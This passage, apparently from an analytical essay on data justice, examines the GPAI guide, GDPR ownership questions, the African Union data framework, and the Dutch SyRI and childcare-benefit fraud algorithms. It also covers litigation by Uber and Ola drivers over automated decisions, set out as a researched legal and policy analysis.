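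It is also unclear who counts as the community. The tractor drivers may be hired labourers, and the company could use what it learns on farms that never had a sensor. Singh and Gurumurthy acknowledge that rival claims need much more theoretical work. Viljoen avoids some of this difficulty by asking for a democratic decision on how to use the data, which does not require first settling who owns them.

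Parts of the access right already exist. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let the user of a connected product, such as a tractor, obtain the data it generates and have them sent to another company. The Act gives this right to each user separately, so a co-operative would need its members to ask one by one or authorise it to act for them. In India, a government committee proposed community rights in non-personal data in 2020, but the Act Parliament passed in 2023 covers only personal data.

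### Does data protection treat data as property?

Howson and Gillwald claim that current frameworks treat data as personal property, and that this approach lets companies build up enormous collections of data that belong to nobody in particular. The first claim already looks doubtful for the GDPR, their main example, because the rent claimant has rights against the city but doesn't own her file. A fuller test is whether the regulation gives a person any of an owner's usual powers.

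An owner can sell her property and give up her claim to it. Under the GDPR, a person can consent to a company using her data in exchange for a discount, but Article 7 lets her withdraw that consent at any time. She also can't sign away her right to see the data or have them corrected. In its 2019 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board stated that personal data are not a tradeable commodity.

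An owner can usually keep others off her property, but a tax office can hold a person's income records for decades against her wishes. Under Recital 4, in the regulation's introduction, the right to data protection is not absolute and has to be considered in relation to its function in society and balanced against other rights.

Property also passes to an owner's heirs, but under Recital 27 the GDPR does not apply to dead people's data. Member states may make their own rules for that data. The regulation mentions intellectual property in Recital 63, to protect things like a company's copyright in its software when someone asks to see their data.

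Two provisions come closer to Howson and Gillwald's description. Recital 7 states that people should have control of their own personal data. Article 20 somewhat resembles a property right, since it lets a person take data she provided to one company and move them to another. But it applies only if the first company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract, and that company may often keep a copy. This control is closer to a patient's rights over her treatment than to ownership.

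The claim about property also distracts from a better argument about the value of data that identify nobody. A company that lawfully anonymizes its users' records can learn from them and sell the results without owing the users anything. Property rights don't cause this, and the GDPR was never meant to divide up profits. Of the primers, IT for Change's takes ownership most seriously and would extend it to communities.

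### Can anyone enforce a pillar?

If the official in the rent-scoring city answers all the questions honestly, files the answers and carries on as before, she breaks no rule, and claimants have no one to complain to. Lawyers might reasonably object that the pillars impose no duties, set no thresholds and have no regulator to enforce them.

The lack of thresholds matters most when everyone agrees on the facts. In the city, the software held up 450 honest people in the poorer districts and 90 elsewhere. An official who takes the equity pillar seriously would find this gap, but the guide doesn't specify how large a gap is too large. American hiring guidelines adopted in 1978 were cruder but more useful because they set a threshold. They generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as evidence of a problem. People have argued ever since about whether four-fifths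 is the right fraction, but an employer could work out in advance whether a hiring test was likely to cause trouble.

Leslie and colleagues do cover accountability elsewhere in the guide. An annex on human rights includes the right to an effective remedy and cites the treaties that protect it. A lawyer can look up those treaties, but the remedy comes from them and not from the guide.

In the guide's defence, it is for people who make laws, and nobody enforces a checklist for drafting laws. Non-binding principles have also become law before. In 1980 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted eight privacy principles that no court could enforce, and they influenced data protection laws around the world. One made the organisation that controls the data accountable for following the others. The principles were fairly easy for legislators to turn into duties because they already described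 what a particular organisation should do.

Some of the GPAI questions pass the same test. One asks whether anyone has published an assessment of a system's social and ethical effects. The GDPR doesn't require a city to publish its impact assessment, so a legislator could add a sentence making publication compulsory, and a regulator could check compliance in a few minutes. Other questions can't be turned into rules this way. One asks officials how they can advance policies that further "economic equity and justice", which is too broad to show them where to start.

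The reply also assumes that policymakers will read the guide, but the Indian researchers could barely get them to discuss it. A shorter document with ten model clauses, each naming who must do what by when, would probably have been more useful to a ministry with three lawyers. It would also have been harder to agree on, and the Turing team deliberately avoided telling people in other countries what justice requires. I think that is a good reason not to write a universal definition, but a weaker reason to leave out examples of laws, since a country can reject an example that doesn't suit it.

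### The African Union's framework

The African Union (AU) took a more institutional approach. In February 2022, while the Turing team's partners were still holding workshops, ministers from its member states endorsed a Data Policy Framework for the continent. Research ICT Africa, Howson and Gillwald's organisation, had invited comments on a draft the year before, so some of the same people influenced both projects. CIPESA quotes the draft's aim of a shared vision for data "in a just and fair manner", and the final framework includes justice among its principles. Under the framework, states should ensure that data is used lawfully and that nobody uses it to discriminate unfairly.

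Most of the framework, though, concerns institutions and markets. The AU wants each state to have an independent, adequately funded data protection authority that co-operates with the competition and telecoms regulators. It also wants data to move between African countries so that local firms can grow. Officials using the GPAI guide are left to think about who has power, whereas the framework specifies which offices their government should set up. Campaigners can check whether the authority exists, what its budget is and whether a minister can dismiss its head.

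The framework is not binding either. The AU does have a binding treaty, the 2014 convention on cyber security and personal data protection, and CIPESA suggests using it to advance data justice. The convention contains basic principles for handling personal data and stricter ones for sensitive data. But it came into force only in June 2023, when 15 of the AU's 55 members had ratified it, and it binds only the countries that have ratified it.

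Even a well-designed regulator can't do much if other laws undermine it. One of CIPESA's respondents said that Uganda's data protection act of 2019 had come "too late to be effective", because older laws on official secrets, terrorism and computer misuse gave the state sweeping powers over data. Respondents also noticed that the Ugandan police's annual crime report had no figures on torture by the state, despite widespread reports of it. Data protection law gives nobody the right to statistics that the police have chosen not to collect, so the justice framing does cover a problem here that the law doesn't.

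### After the partnership

In July 2024, GPAI combined its work with the OECD's work on AI in a partnership that kept the GPAI name. The OECD now hosts the data justice guide on its website, and a notice in the guide still describes GPAI as "a separate entity from the OECD". Countries in the partnership commit to the OECD's principles on AI, which list social justice among their values but don't mention data justice.

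Other policy papers have cited some of the project's work. T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency in 2024, cited GPAI's policy brief in a paper on fair data governance to support the point that a few global companies have most of the power to turn data into intelligence. Many others share this view, and it does not depend on GPAI's pillars.

The discussion among governments has since moved to the United Nations. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. In it, governments asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance that included members from outside government. The group was to report no later than the Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026.

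The Compact suggests that the group's recommendations might cover basic principles for governing data, ways for countries' data systems to work together, safe flows of data across borders, and how to share the benefits of data. Singh and Gurumurthy asked how to share those benefits, and the question is now before a body in which poorer countries are in the majority. African governments that had no seat in GPAI can take part in the debate, and so can China, which was not a GPAI member.

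Policies on these topics may conflict. A country that lets data leave freely may find it harder to claim a share of what foreign companies earn from the data. Keeping data at home may also make it easier for the country's own police to search them. The working group can only make recommendations on these conflicts. A farmer who wanted a share of the sowing company's income would still need a national law setting the amount and an authority willing to collect it.

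## The Dutch welfare-fraud systems in court

Nobody could sue officials over their answers to the GPAI guide's questions. But Dutch officials who searched for benefit fraud were bound by the European Convention on Human Rights and data protection law, and they lost cases under both. The cases concern two systems that people often confuse. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) combined many agencies' records to look for fraud in chosen neighbourhoods, until a court stopped it in 2020. The tax authority used a separate model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. That model was a small part of a scandal in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

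### How SyRI worked

Dutch agencies were comparing their files before any law mentioned SyRI. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes a 2005 project that checked welfare recipients' living arrangements in 65 municipalities against water companies' consumption figures. Someone who uses almost no water at her registered address may be living with a partner she hasn't declared. The data protection regulator criticised the project, and investigators then moved such comparisons into a system they called the "black box".

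SyRI had a legal basis from January 2014. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project. They could supply 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, health insurance and whether someone had to take a civic integration course. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, had difficulty thinking of any personal data that the list left out.

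A foundation combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then compared the records with a risk model. Each warning sign earned points, with unlikely signs earning more than common ones. If a person's total passed a threshold, the foundation restored her identity and sent her data to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided whether to file a risk report. The report marked her as worth investigating, but it didn't prove fraud, and agencies couldn't penalise her on the report alone. Nobody had to tell her about the report, which stayed in a register for up to two years and could go to the police and prosecutors.

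The government kept the model secret because it thought people would change their behaviour if they knew the warning signs. It gave only a few examples of these signs, such as a person who has several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registers a number of vehicles within a short time, or a couple who receive benefits at two addresses while living at one.

After 2014 the government started five SyRI projects, including ones in neighbourhoods of Rotterdam, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. At the hearing, its lawyers confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

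### The ruling of February 2020

A coalition sued the state in March 2018. Its members were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two civil rights and privacy groups, an organisation for psychotherapists and their patients, a national council of benefit clients and two writers. The union federation FNV joined them. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, criticised SyRI in a brief to the court, according to *Briefly Noted* (2020).

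The judges turned away the client council because it had no legal personality, and the two writers because they couldn't show that SyRI had processed their data. That second requirement was hard to meet, since the law didn't require anyone to tell people when SyRI had processed their data. The case could go ahead because the remaining organisations could sue in the general interest without naming an affected person.

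They relied mainly on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, home and correspondence. (Article 8 of the EU's Charter, on personal data, is a different provision.) A state may interfere with private life only if it has a legal basis, a legitimate aim and a pressing need, and the interference is proportionate. The judges accepted the aim and the need. The government had put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at €500 million to €1 billion, and the claimants hadn't disputed the figures. The judges also agreed that the government should use new technology against fraud. The claimants objected that the SyRI projects had produced no results, but the judges found nothing in the case law that required the state to prove beforehand that a tool works.

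The court found SyRI disproportionate, mainly because it was too secret. The law didn't specify which facts could raise someone's score or how the model worked, and the government wouldn't explain how the inspectorate had validated it. People with a risk report therefore had no good way to defend themselves, and people without one couldn't check whether the agencies had used their data properly. The government described the model as a simple decision tree, but the judges couldn't confirm that.

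The judges also found too little control over how much data each project used. Each agency checked only whether its own files were necessary. The city could approve its housing records and the tax authority its income records without anyone independent checking whether the combined data was excessive. The committee that advised the minister represented agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The government had carried out one impact assessment, before the GDPR applied, and none for the individual projects.

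The judges used the GDPR's principles to interpret Article 8 and didn't rule on the GDPR itself. They left open whether a risk report is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, though they held that a report has a significant effect on someone's private life. In a 2023 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.

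### Did SyRI discriminate against poor districts?

FNV, Alston and the claimants argued that it did, because searching only poor districts seems to confirm that those districts are the problem, as the extra police patrols did in Los Angeles.

The judges didn't decide the question. They thought using SyRI only in such districts was not necessarily disproportionate. They accepted that the system might link people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background, but without seeing the model they couldn't tell whether the safeguards removed that risk. They counted this uncertainty against the government, as another reason the law needed more transparency.

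The government lost because it kept the system secret, but that secrecy also prevented a finding of discrimination. A government that published its warning signs and appointed an independent reviewer could answer most of the court's objections and resume searches in the same neighbourhoods. Residents of Bloemhof, in Rotterdam, would still face searches that people in richer districts never do, because officials choose the district before the model runs.

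OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls the ruling a clear victory for the residents of targeted neighbourhoods. The ruling ended the searches, and the government didn't appeal. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, Rotterdam and other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. However, the judges held that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8, and they left the agencies' general power to share data in place. Privacy First therefore goes too far when it describes the ruling as an order to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis. The judges also refused to order the government to disclose its risk models or destroy the data it had collected. In 2024 parliament passed a wider law on data sharing between agencies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

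### How nationality entered the childcare checks

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays in advance and checks later, which makes the benefit easy to abuse. From 2011 politicians pushed for a tougher approach. The pressure grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

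*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how, from 2013, a self-learning algorithm scored every new or changed childcare benefit claim on dozens of indicators, such as the number of children. Each month the 100 highest-scoring claims went to an employee, who checked them manually without knowing why the model had chosen them. A check could delay payment while the parent sent in documents.

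One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The regulator could document its use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said it dated from 2013. Nationality has some relevance, because a foreigner qualifies for the benefit only if she lives in the Netherlands lawfully. But the indicator didn't distinguish lawful residents from other foreigners, so a German registered in Utrecht scored the same on it as someone with no right to stay. The tax authority dropped the indicator in 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions.

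Officials also used nationality when they suspected organised fraud. From 2013 staff could request monthly counts of claims by nationality, to see whether any group was suddenly more active. In one email, a staff member asked for an overview by "ethnicity", which the tax authority told the regulator had meant nationality. After fraud tips in 2014, officials retrieved details of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had claimed since the start of 2013, and of everyone with Bulgarian nationality who had claimed between the start of June 2013 and the start of 2014. They found 6,074 Ghanaians and 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit. The lists included people who also had Dutch nationality.

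Accounts differ on how much a second nationality mattered. The model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, while the fraud searches routinely included second nationality. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax authority has admitted subjecting 11,000 people to extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. But in an answer to MPs published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government denied that case handlers had selected people on that basis.

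### Debts, lost homes and the number affected

The same DutchNews article reports that between 2004 and 2019 the tax office stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes. If a mother received €12,000 in a year and couldn't prove she had paid €300 of her own share of the fees, the office could demand the full €12,000. The Council of State, acting as the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

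Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Marriages broke up, people lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. Some of these families may have had other serious problems, so the figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused.

Estimates of how many people were affected depend on what one counts. The regulator thought that the improper use of nationality had affected hundreds of thousands of people and possibly more than a million, but most of them suffered no known loss. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. The model can't have selected most of these parents, because at 100 claims a month it would have sent about 3,100 to staff during the 31 months for which the regulator could document the nationality indicator. The all-or-nothing rule and the investigations of whole childcare agencies must account for much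 more of the harm.

### What the regulator found

The regulator had advised the government in 2012 to stop recording second nationalities for Dutch citizens. In April 2017 it received a tip that the tax authority was using them in its childcare checks. That July the head of the tax authority wrongly told the regulator that the office held no such data and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits department corrected this only in April 2019. Later that year the tax authority asked three times for an extension on a request for information and still missed the deadline.

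The regulator imposed its fine in November 2021. Its formal decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), found three practices unlawful: storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, using nationality in the risk model, and using it in the fraud searches. None was necessary for paying or supervising the benefit.

The regulator then found that the risk model and the fraud searches were also discriminatory. It read the GDPR's fairness principle as including the EU Charter's ban on discrimination. It asked whether the tax authority had treated comparable people differently, to their disadvantage, without a reasonable and objective justification. A lawful foreign resident and a Dutch citizen can both qualify for childcare benefit, but the foreign resident was more likely to be checked. The authority could have used a better indicator that combined nationality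 with registration in a Dutch municipality or a valid residence permit.

The tax authority had told the regulator that the nationality indicator helped its predictions until 2018. The regulator still found the indicator discriminatory from 2016, so its predictive value did not excuse its use. A privacy complaint would hardly have raised this issue, since the tax authority needed to know applicants' nationality anyway.

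This finding weakens the claim that data protection law deals only with privacy. It also shows that finding discrimination can depend on the power to investigate. The Hague judges had to leave the question of discrimination open because the government wouldn't show them SyRI's model. The data protection regulator, which could demand the childcare model's scorecards, inspect the computer systems and question staff, found the indicator.

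The €2.75 million fine consisted of €750,000 for storing second nationalities and €1 million for each of the two discriminatory practices. The regulator chose a higher band for those practices because a public body had discriminated. The minister accepted the findings.

In April 2022 the regulator fined the finance ministry another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which was separate from the risk model. The list also covered taxes and other benefits, and included only some of the childcare parents, according to DutchNews (2022). EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) lists the grounds, including inaccurate data, poor security and a failure to involve the data protection officer properly in the impact assessment.

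As the Dutch tax publisher Nextens points out, these fines amounted to the government fining itself. Even if the regulator could have divided the €2.75 million among 40,000 parents, each would have received about €69. The regulator has continued to supervise the tax authority, and in August 2025 asked it for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 and other rules (Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie*, 2025). In March 2026 it was still reviewing how the authority organises its privacy work (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, 2026).

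### Amnesty's charge of racial profiling

The regulator had found discrimination by nationality. The finance ministry's memo *Kabinetsreactie rapport AP* (2020) stressed that the regulator had not found racial discrimination or ethnic profiling. But Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) argued that racial profiling was part of the risk model's design.

The model that Amnesty concentrated on used "not Dutch" as a warning sign, which falls more heavily on ethnic minorities, whatever its designers intended. But the model counted Dutch citizens of Turkish or Surinamese descent as Dutch, so it missed many of the people one would expect racial profiling to target. The searches for Ghanaians and Bulgarians, which included Dutch citizens, are stronger evidence of ethnic targeting.

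Amnesty also described the model's importance in two different ways. Its summary, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), presents the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents as a result of the system. Its Q&A, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The model chose 100 claims a month, which fits the second description.

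Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva explain that Amnesty wants a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for either to score people's risk of crime or fraud. Under the ban, officials could still check whether a foreign parent has a residence permit. The ban would be harder to apply to proxies, because addresses, incomes and family sizes all vary with ethnicity. A strict reading might have stopped SyRI from concentrating on particular districts, a practice the Hague judges were willing to allow in some cases.

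Global Times' *Victims of Dutch child-care benefits scandal struggle to move on* (2022) reports that 55 parents filed a complaint of racial discrimination against the tax authority. One of them, Martine van Bruggen, had first assumed that "a bug in the system" was behind the demand for thousands of euros. The Netherlands' human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, also pointed to findings that parents may have been discriminated against.

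### Compensation in 2026

Neither fine cancelled a parent's debt, and it took political pressure to get relief. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The government promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each and cancelled or took over many of their debts. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. The minimum payments to 40,000 people total €1.2 billion, more than 400 times the first fine.

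Parents had to apply to a unit of the ministry that had pursued them, and many waited years for a full assessment of their losses. Disputes were continuing in July 2026, when the newest story on DutchNews' *Childcare benefits scandal* page reported families' shock at new repayment demands. Other stories there covered an offer of €5,000 to families who dropped their claims, and children who were still suffering from what had happened to their parents.

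### Would a justice framing have helped?

A justice framing would probably not have saved many families from debt, though this is a judgement about events that didn't happen. Most of the damage came from a repayment rule. Someone who asked who was being harmed would have noticed this, but the national ombudsman noticed it without a theory of data, concluding in 2017 that the tax authority's approach was disproportionately harsh. The ombudsman had no power to make the authority stop. An official who could suspend debt collection while parents' complaints were pending would have helped them more than a better account of the injustice.

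The framing might have mattered more for income. The regulator examined nationality, while the falsely accused parents came mostly from low-income families. Poorer parents receive larger childcare benefits, so their mistakes cost the state more, which gives an office trying to recover money a reason to check them first. That might count as an objective justification under the regulator's test. Someone concerned with distribution would still object that the checks fell on the people least able to repay, and could have asked for a limit on repayments or for checks before the benefits were paid.

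Dencik thinks rights-based litigation turns injustice into an individual matter. In the Dutch cases, that criticism fits the remedies better than the lawsuits. Organisations brought the SyRI case, and the regulator condemned practices that affected whole groups. But parents had to seek compensation one by one, with little say in how the scheme worked.

A stronger collective voice could have mattered most in SyRI. The client council that the judges turned away has a legal role in consulting with the minister on benefits policy. If the minister had needed its consent for each project, residents could have challenged the choice of their district before anyone collected their files. The council might still have agreed to some projects, since people on benefits also resent fraud.

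## Ride-hailing drivers' use of data protection law

Ride-hailing drivers can show that a company has processed their data, because it records every trip and rating under their names. In the SyRI case, the Hague court dismissed the claims of two writers because they couldn't show that the system had processed theirs. In July 2020 four British drivers asked a court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to make the company show them their data and explain how its software used it. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), alleged that Uber kept "secret driver profiles" with tags for lateness, cancelled trips, "inappropriate behaviour" and attitude.

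The union wanted drivers' data to support employment claims as well as to protect their privacy. Uber had told courts in several countries that its drivers were self-employed and that it didn't manage them, and a file grading a driver's attitude would count against this claim. In February 2021 James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, two former Uber drivers who led the union, won their case in the UK Supreme Court, which held that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay. Uber then extended these to its 70,000 British drivers, but it counted working time only from when a driver accepted a trip. Drivers who wanted to claim pay for waiting time needed Uber's records.

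Farrar also directs Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation that helps drivers to request their data and pools the results. It works as a data trust, holding people's data and managing it on their behalf. A driver's own file can show that she made £110 on Tuesday, but not whether the app has cut fares for everyone or is giving her worse trips than other drivers. Comparing two hundred drivers' files might show this. The GDPR gives the right of access to individuals, not unions, but if enough drivers use it and share their data, their union can see how the system treats the workforce.

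### Three rulings in March 2021

The Amsterdam district court decided three cases on 11 March 2021. Two were about access to data, one against Uber and one against Ola, an Indian competitor with a Dutch subsidiary. The third was about dismissals. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the dismissed drivers complained that Uber had closed their accounts over irregular trips that it associated with fraud, or for using software to manipulate its app, and had given them no further explanation or right of appeal.

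The drivers relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes alone. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed each case. The judges accepted this and ruled against the drivers. The same court did order Uber to reinstate some drivers that year, but by default, because Uber had not appeared, so nobody had tested the arguments.

The drivers did better on access in the Ola ruling. Ola had to explain the main criteria its software used to make deductions from drivers' earnings. It also had to show drivers the ratings passengers had given them, with names removed, and the information behind their "earning profile" and "fraud probability score". But the judges rejected the request for all personal data as too general and let Ola keep supplying the files in the same format. Two accounts of the ruling differ, and each is partly right. UK Human Rights Blog reported that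 it broke new ground on the rights of workers managed by algorithms, while Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, recorded it as a decision that Ola did not need to provide further data.

The companies had also argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they and their union wanted the data for other purposes, such as suing. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the court disagreed. The court held that a person needs no reason beyond the fact that a company is processing data about him, and that wanting to clarify his position in employment law or gather evidence "does not mean that the applicants abuse their rights". If the court had accepted the companies' argument, a company could have refused every request that came through Worker Info Exchange.

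### The appeals of April 2023

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely for the drivers in all three cases. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the dismissal case involved three drivers from Britain and one from Portugal, and that the Uber access case involved six from Britain.

On dismissals, Uber said that a risk team in Kraków investigated by hand whenever the software signalled possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the judges found no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and the court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a set of London barristers, and that software had therefore made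 the decisions alone. Uber had to give the drivers the data behind their dismissals so that they could check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used.

The judges also treated several routine decisions as automated decisions that significantly affect drivers, including how the apps assign rides, calculate prices and rate drivers. The lower court had not accepted this for the matching of drivers with passengers.

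*Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note by Metikoš (2023), explains that the companies had to name the factors that went into a decision and give their relative weight "at an aggregated level". The explanation had to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons. A driver might learn that distance from the passenger counts for more than her rating when Uber assigns a trip, but she would not get the code. This was still more than Sandra Wachter and two colleagues thought the GDPR required. They argued in 2017 that it entitles people only to general information about how a system works, not to the reasons for a particular decision.

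Uber and Ola objected that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could give a partial explanation and still adequately protect their secrets. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled, in an Austrian case about credit scoring, that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides what the person may see.

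The format of the data also mattered, at least to anyone who wanted to pool them. WageIndicator reports that Uber had sent PDF files, and that the court held that a PDF is not a "structured, common, and machine-readable form". Copying ten thousand trips out of PDFs can take days, while adding them up from a spreadsheet takes seconds.

The drivers won only in part. The court refused one driver's request for information and limited the right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš criticises this limit. He finds the court's reading of the English and French texts unconvincing and prefers the view of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 required an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

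The limit could have odd results. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and staff in Kraków confirm every case. A court would probably call the review symbolic, and all 1,000 drivers could demand an explanation. If the staff read the files properly and cleared 200 drivers, the other 800 could still ask for their data, but not for an explanation of how the software had picked them out, even though a fraud score may still have decided their cases in practice.

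### What Uber and Ola did next

In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying with the April decision on two dismissed drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Ola closed its British service in 2024, saying it wanted to concentrate on India.

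Meanwhile, French drivers had taken a different route. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection regulator on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The French regulator passed the investigation to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the three fines that followed:

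- €10 million in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly
- €290 million in July 2024, for sending personal data outside the EU
- €825 million in August 2026, for automated decisions to block drivers

The first of these shows how a company can weaken a right without refusing anyone. Drivers had to request their data through a form in Uber's app. The regulator found that the form took too many steps to reach and that the wording of those steps did not lead people to it (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023). Uber answered, correctly, that no law or guideline specifies how many steps are allowed. But when a union wants a few hundred drivers to request their data, some will give up at each extra screen.

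The third fine covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud. It also blocked drivers with low ratings, either temporarily or, if their ratings stayed low, permanently. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said that Uber had given drivers no warning and that a person should have checked each decision first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine. The earlier fines are also unresolved, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026).

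The fine comes to about €4.8 million for each driver in the complaint, but none of it goes to them. A driver who lost a month's income in 2019 would have to sue separately to recover it. The two drivers in the Amsterdam case obtained a much smaller order against Uber, but its penalties were payable to them.

### Data rights or bargaining power?

Using the GDPR gives drivers an advantage over relying on employment law, because it protects anyone whose data a company processes. Most employment rights apply only once a driver is shown to be an employee, which companies can spend years contesting. The Amsterdam judges didn't need to decide whether the drivers were employees.

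Pooled data has also produced evidence about pay. In 2025 Reuben Binns and other researchers at Oxford University, working with drivers and union organisers, analysed about 1.5 million trips from the records of 258 British Uber drivers. They compared trips before and after Uber introduced a pricing system in 2023 under which fares vary from trip to trip. After the change, Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, drivers' hourly pay fell, and they spent more time waiting. No driver could have found these overall patterns in their own records alone. The drivers volunteered, so they may not be typical, but comparing trips before and after the change makes it less likely that the results are due only to who took part.

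Some legal scholars think this use of the right is legitimate and deserves support. René Mahieu and Jef Ausloos argued in 2020 that the right of access has a collective side, because people who combine what they learn can check a powerful organisation in a way that one person can't. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance*, a chapter on the Amsterdam cases, calls them a prime example of people using data rights against unequal power. It also calls them unconventional, since a person conventionally asks for her file to check whether it is accurate and lawful. Pooling data also creates obligations, because a data trust that holds hundreds of drivers' location histories is a controller under the GDPR and has the same duty as Uber to keep them safe.

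The opposite reading is that workers end up arguing about data because they can't get a hearing about pay and power. None of the Amsterdam rulings raised a fare. A driver who gets a perfect explanation of Uber's prices still has to accept the price or turn down the trip. The 2021 Supreme Court case, which was not about data protection, brought drivers a minimum wage and holiday pay.

Dencik leans towards this reading, in line with her wider criticism of individual rights. She observes that unions often take up data rights where employment law is missing or badly enforced. In a 2021 chapter, she proposed "data justice unionism" as an alternative. The phrase adapts "social justice unionism", under which unions campaign with other movements on issues beyond the workplace. Unions would treat data systems as part of the dispute over who controls work, and would work with people who face similar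 systems in welfare or policing. Such a union might question whether passengers' ratings should decide anyone's livelihood, and strike over the issue, rather than ask Uber to explain how it calculates a rating. Dencik wants campaigners to take up these issues themselves, whereas those she interviewed in 2015 had left surveillance to specialists.

Unions can also use laws other than data protection law. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that the food delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated against riders, because its system reduced their access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. The ruling dealt directly with the right to strike, which a request for personal data can address only indirectly.

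Which reading fits depends on the harm. If Uber has wrongly labelled a driver a fraudster, the dispute is about data, and seeing the evidence is most of what she needs to clear her name. In a dispute over pay, the data are only evidence, and someone still has to use them to bargain or sue. But a union bargaining over fares would find 1.5 million trip records useful, so the two approaches compete mainly for money and time. A small union that spends three years in court in Amsterdam has less of both left for recruiting drivers at the airport.

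### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since given workers' representatives some of the powers that the drivers tried to gain by using their individual rights. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers the roughly 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) explains its main changes. If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The company must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them. It must also consult workers' representatives before changing those systems, and give workers a private channel to communicate and organise.

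The directive closes several gaps that the Amsterdam cases exposed. Its transparency rules cover systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a company can't avoid explaining a fraud score by having an employee approve it. A platform must give its data protection impact assessment to workers' representatives, which the GDPR does not require. The directive also bans some data practices, including processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state, even if workers agree to them individually or through collective bargaining.

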